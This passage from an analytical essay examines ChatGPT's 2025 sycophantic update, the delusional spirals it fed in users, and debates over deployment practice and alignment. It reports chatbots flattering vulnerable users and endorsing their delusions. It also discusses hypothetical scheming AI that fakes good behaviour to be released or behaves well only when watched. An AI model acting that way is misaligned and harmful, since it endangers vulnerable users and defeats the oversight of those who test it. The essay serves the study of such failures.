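OpenAI's argument is about how powerful each new system is. HH was a small step in that sense, and OpenAI did not announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. But within two days, it released HH to everyone who used ChatGPT's default model. The harm an update can do also depends on how many people use it.

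OpenAI could have learned about the harm by exposing far fewer people. For example, it could have given a new version to 1% of its 500 million weekly users for two months. At its later estimate of 0.07% a week, about 3,500 of those 5 million people would have shown possible signs of psychosis or mania each week even without the new version. If the new version had doubled that rate, another 3,500 would have shown them each week, an increase large enough to detect easily. A full release would have added 350,000 a week. The other 99% of users would have waited two months for better mathematics and coding, a real disadvantage for a company with strong competitors.

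OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company first released only for limited internal use. During that use, the company saw failures that its tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. OpenAI concludes that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

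OpenAI says it found and addressed the failures before a public release, which would make this a better example of the policy than ChatGPT in 2025. But the failures were unwanted actions by the model, which employees can see in a record of what it did. Delusions develop in the user over days or months, and a small group of employees might never have experienced one.

### Is the episode a warning about alignment?

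In *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, Soares and Yudkowsky answer no and say they are worried about future AI. They still see the 2025 cases as early evidence that AI systems can fail to pursue the aims people intend. Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert* quotes Soares saying that Adam Raine's case "illustrates the seed of a problem" that would become catastrophic if AI grew smarter.

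In *AI-Induced Psychosis* (August 2025), Soares and Yudkowsky note that ChatGPT can explain why nobody should tell a person close to psychosis that he is a genius uncovering the secrets of the universe, yet it told users exactly that. OpenAI did not intend this and had every reason to stop it, but the behaviour continued for months. Soares and Yudkowsky conclude that training gives developers an unreliable imitation of what they wanted. They compare ChatGPT to a man named John who agrees that flattering a vulnerable friend is harmful but keeps doing it. They would not trust John with great power, even if the friend might have become ill anyway.

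In Østergaard's test, ChatGPT accurately listed the risks of the conversation it had just encouraged. A direct question about good practice gives the model a very different context from three weeks of shared enthusiasm, which is a simpler explanation than the hypocrisy that the comparison with John suggests. Soares and Yudkowsky can accept this explanation, since they say the exact reason for John's behaviour doesn't matter. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that a model that answers questions about psychosis well will treat a psychotic user well.

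Their claim that OpenAI tried and failed is weaker. Over one April weekend, the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions from matching the user's "vibe" to avoiding "sycophantic flattery". But it restored another sycophantic version and was not yet searching conversations for distress, so its failure is weak evidence of what a determined effort could achieve. The company's more recent models have endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, including in outside tests.

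Soares and Yudkowsky expected companies to reduce the problem and predicted that other faults would follow, because the underlying cause would remain. The two claims are consistent, but together they mean an improvement on delusions can't count against their theory. Researchers could test the prediction by tracking whether serious new faults keep appearing as fast as developers correct old ones.

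### Or a product fault that feedback improved?

Willison compares OpenAI's explanation of HH to "a good outage postmortem", the report that engineers write after a service fails, and calls the fault an "AI personality bug". The comparison fits HH well because OpenAI restored the previous version and began adding a test for the fault. It fits delusional spirals less well because some of the damage was to people's lives, and a rollback could not undo that.

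*Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, calls delusions troubling and suicide tragic, but says the problem has affected very few people "as far as anyone knows". Nobody has measured how many people chatbots have made ill. A small number would justify keeping chatbots available to everyone else, but not leaving a known fault in them.

*Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm*, a post on LessWrong, disagrees with Soares and Yudkowsky about what went wrong. It argues that training on human feedback worked, but that developers had chosen the wrong target, because people reward things that are bad for them, much as they scroll through social media for hours.

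OpenAI's account of HH supports this view of flattery, because the company added users' approval as a training signal and the resulting model flattered them. It is less clear why chatbots so often claimed to be conscious. Users may have rewarded those claims too, but OpenAI's posts about April don't mention them. If the training target was the problem, developers can improve it by measuring whether users are better off weeks later, but a better target will help less if training itself is unreliable.

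### Harms that a system might hide

According to the LessWrong post, unhealthy relationships with chatbots are useful practice for later problems, and it is lucky that some of the early cases were so extreme. The post describes scheming, in which a very capable AI deceives people to pursue its own goals, as an exception that could "totally blindside us".

The 2025 cases show that a company can overlook a harm that nobody is hiding. ChatGPT wrote its harmful replies in plain text that anyone with the transcript could read, and the cases provide no evidence that AI systems scheme. A hidden harm would take longer to find if all else were equal, but it may not be, because OpenAI already tested major new models for dangerous abilities such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, while its release tests did not include sycophancy. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are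 "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

Soares and Yudkowsky fear that a smarter AI could fake good behaviour because it realises that engineers will then release it. Williams and colleagues' model is a limited parallel. It could do well on standard tests while manipulating gullible users, though we need not assume that it planned this to get released. A company could find that fault by reading those users' conversations. But if a system behaved well whenever it expected somebody to check, reading more conversations might not help, and developers would need other evidence, such as measurements of its internal activity.
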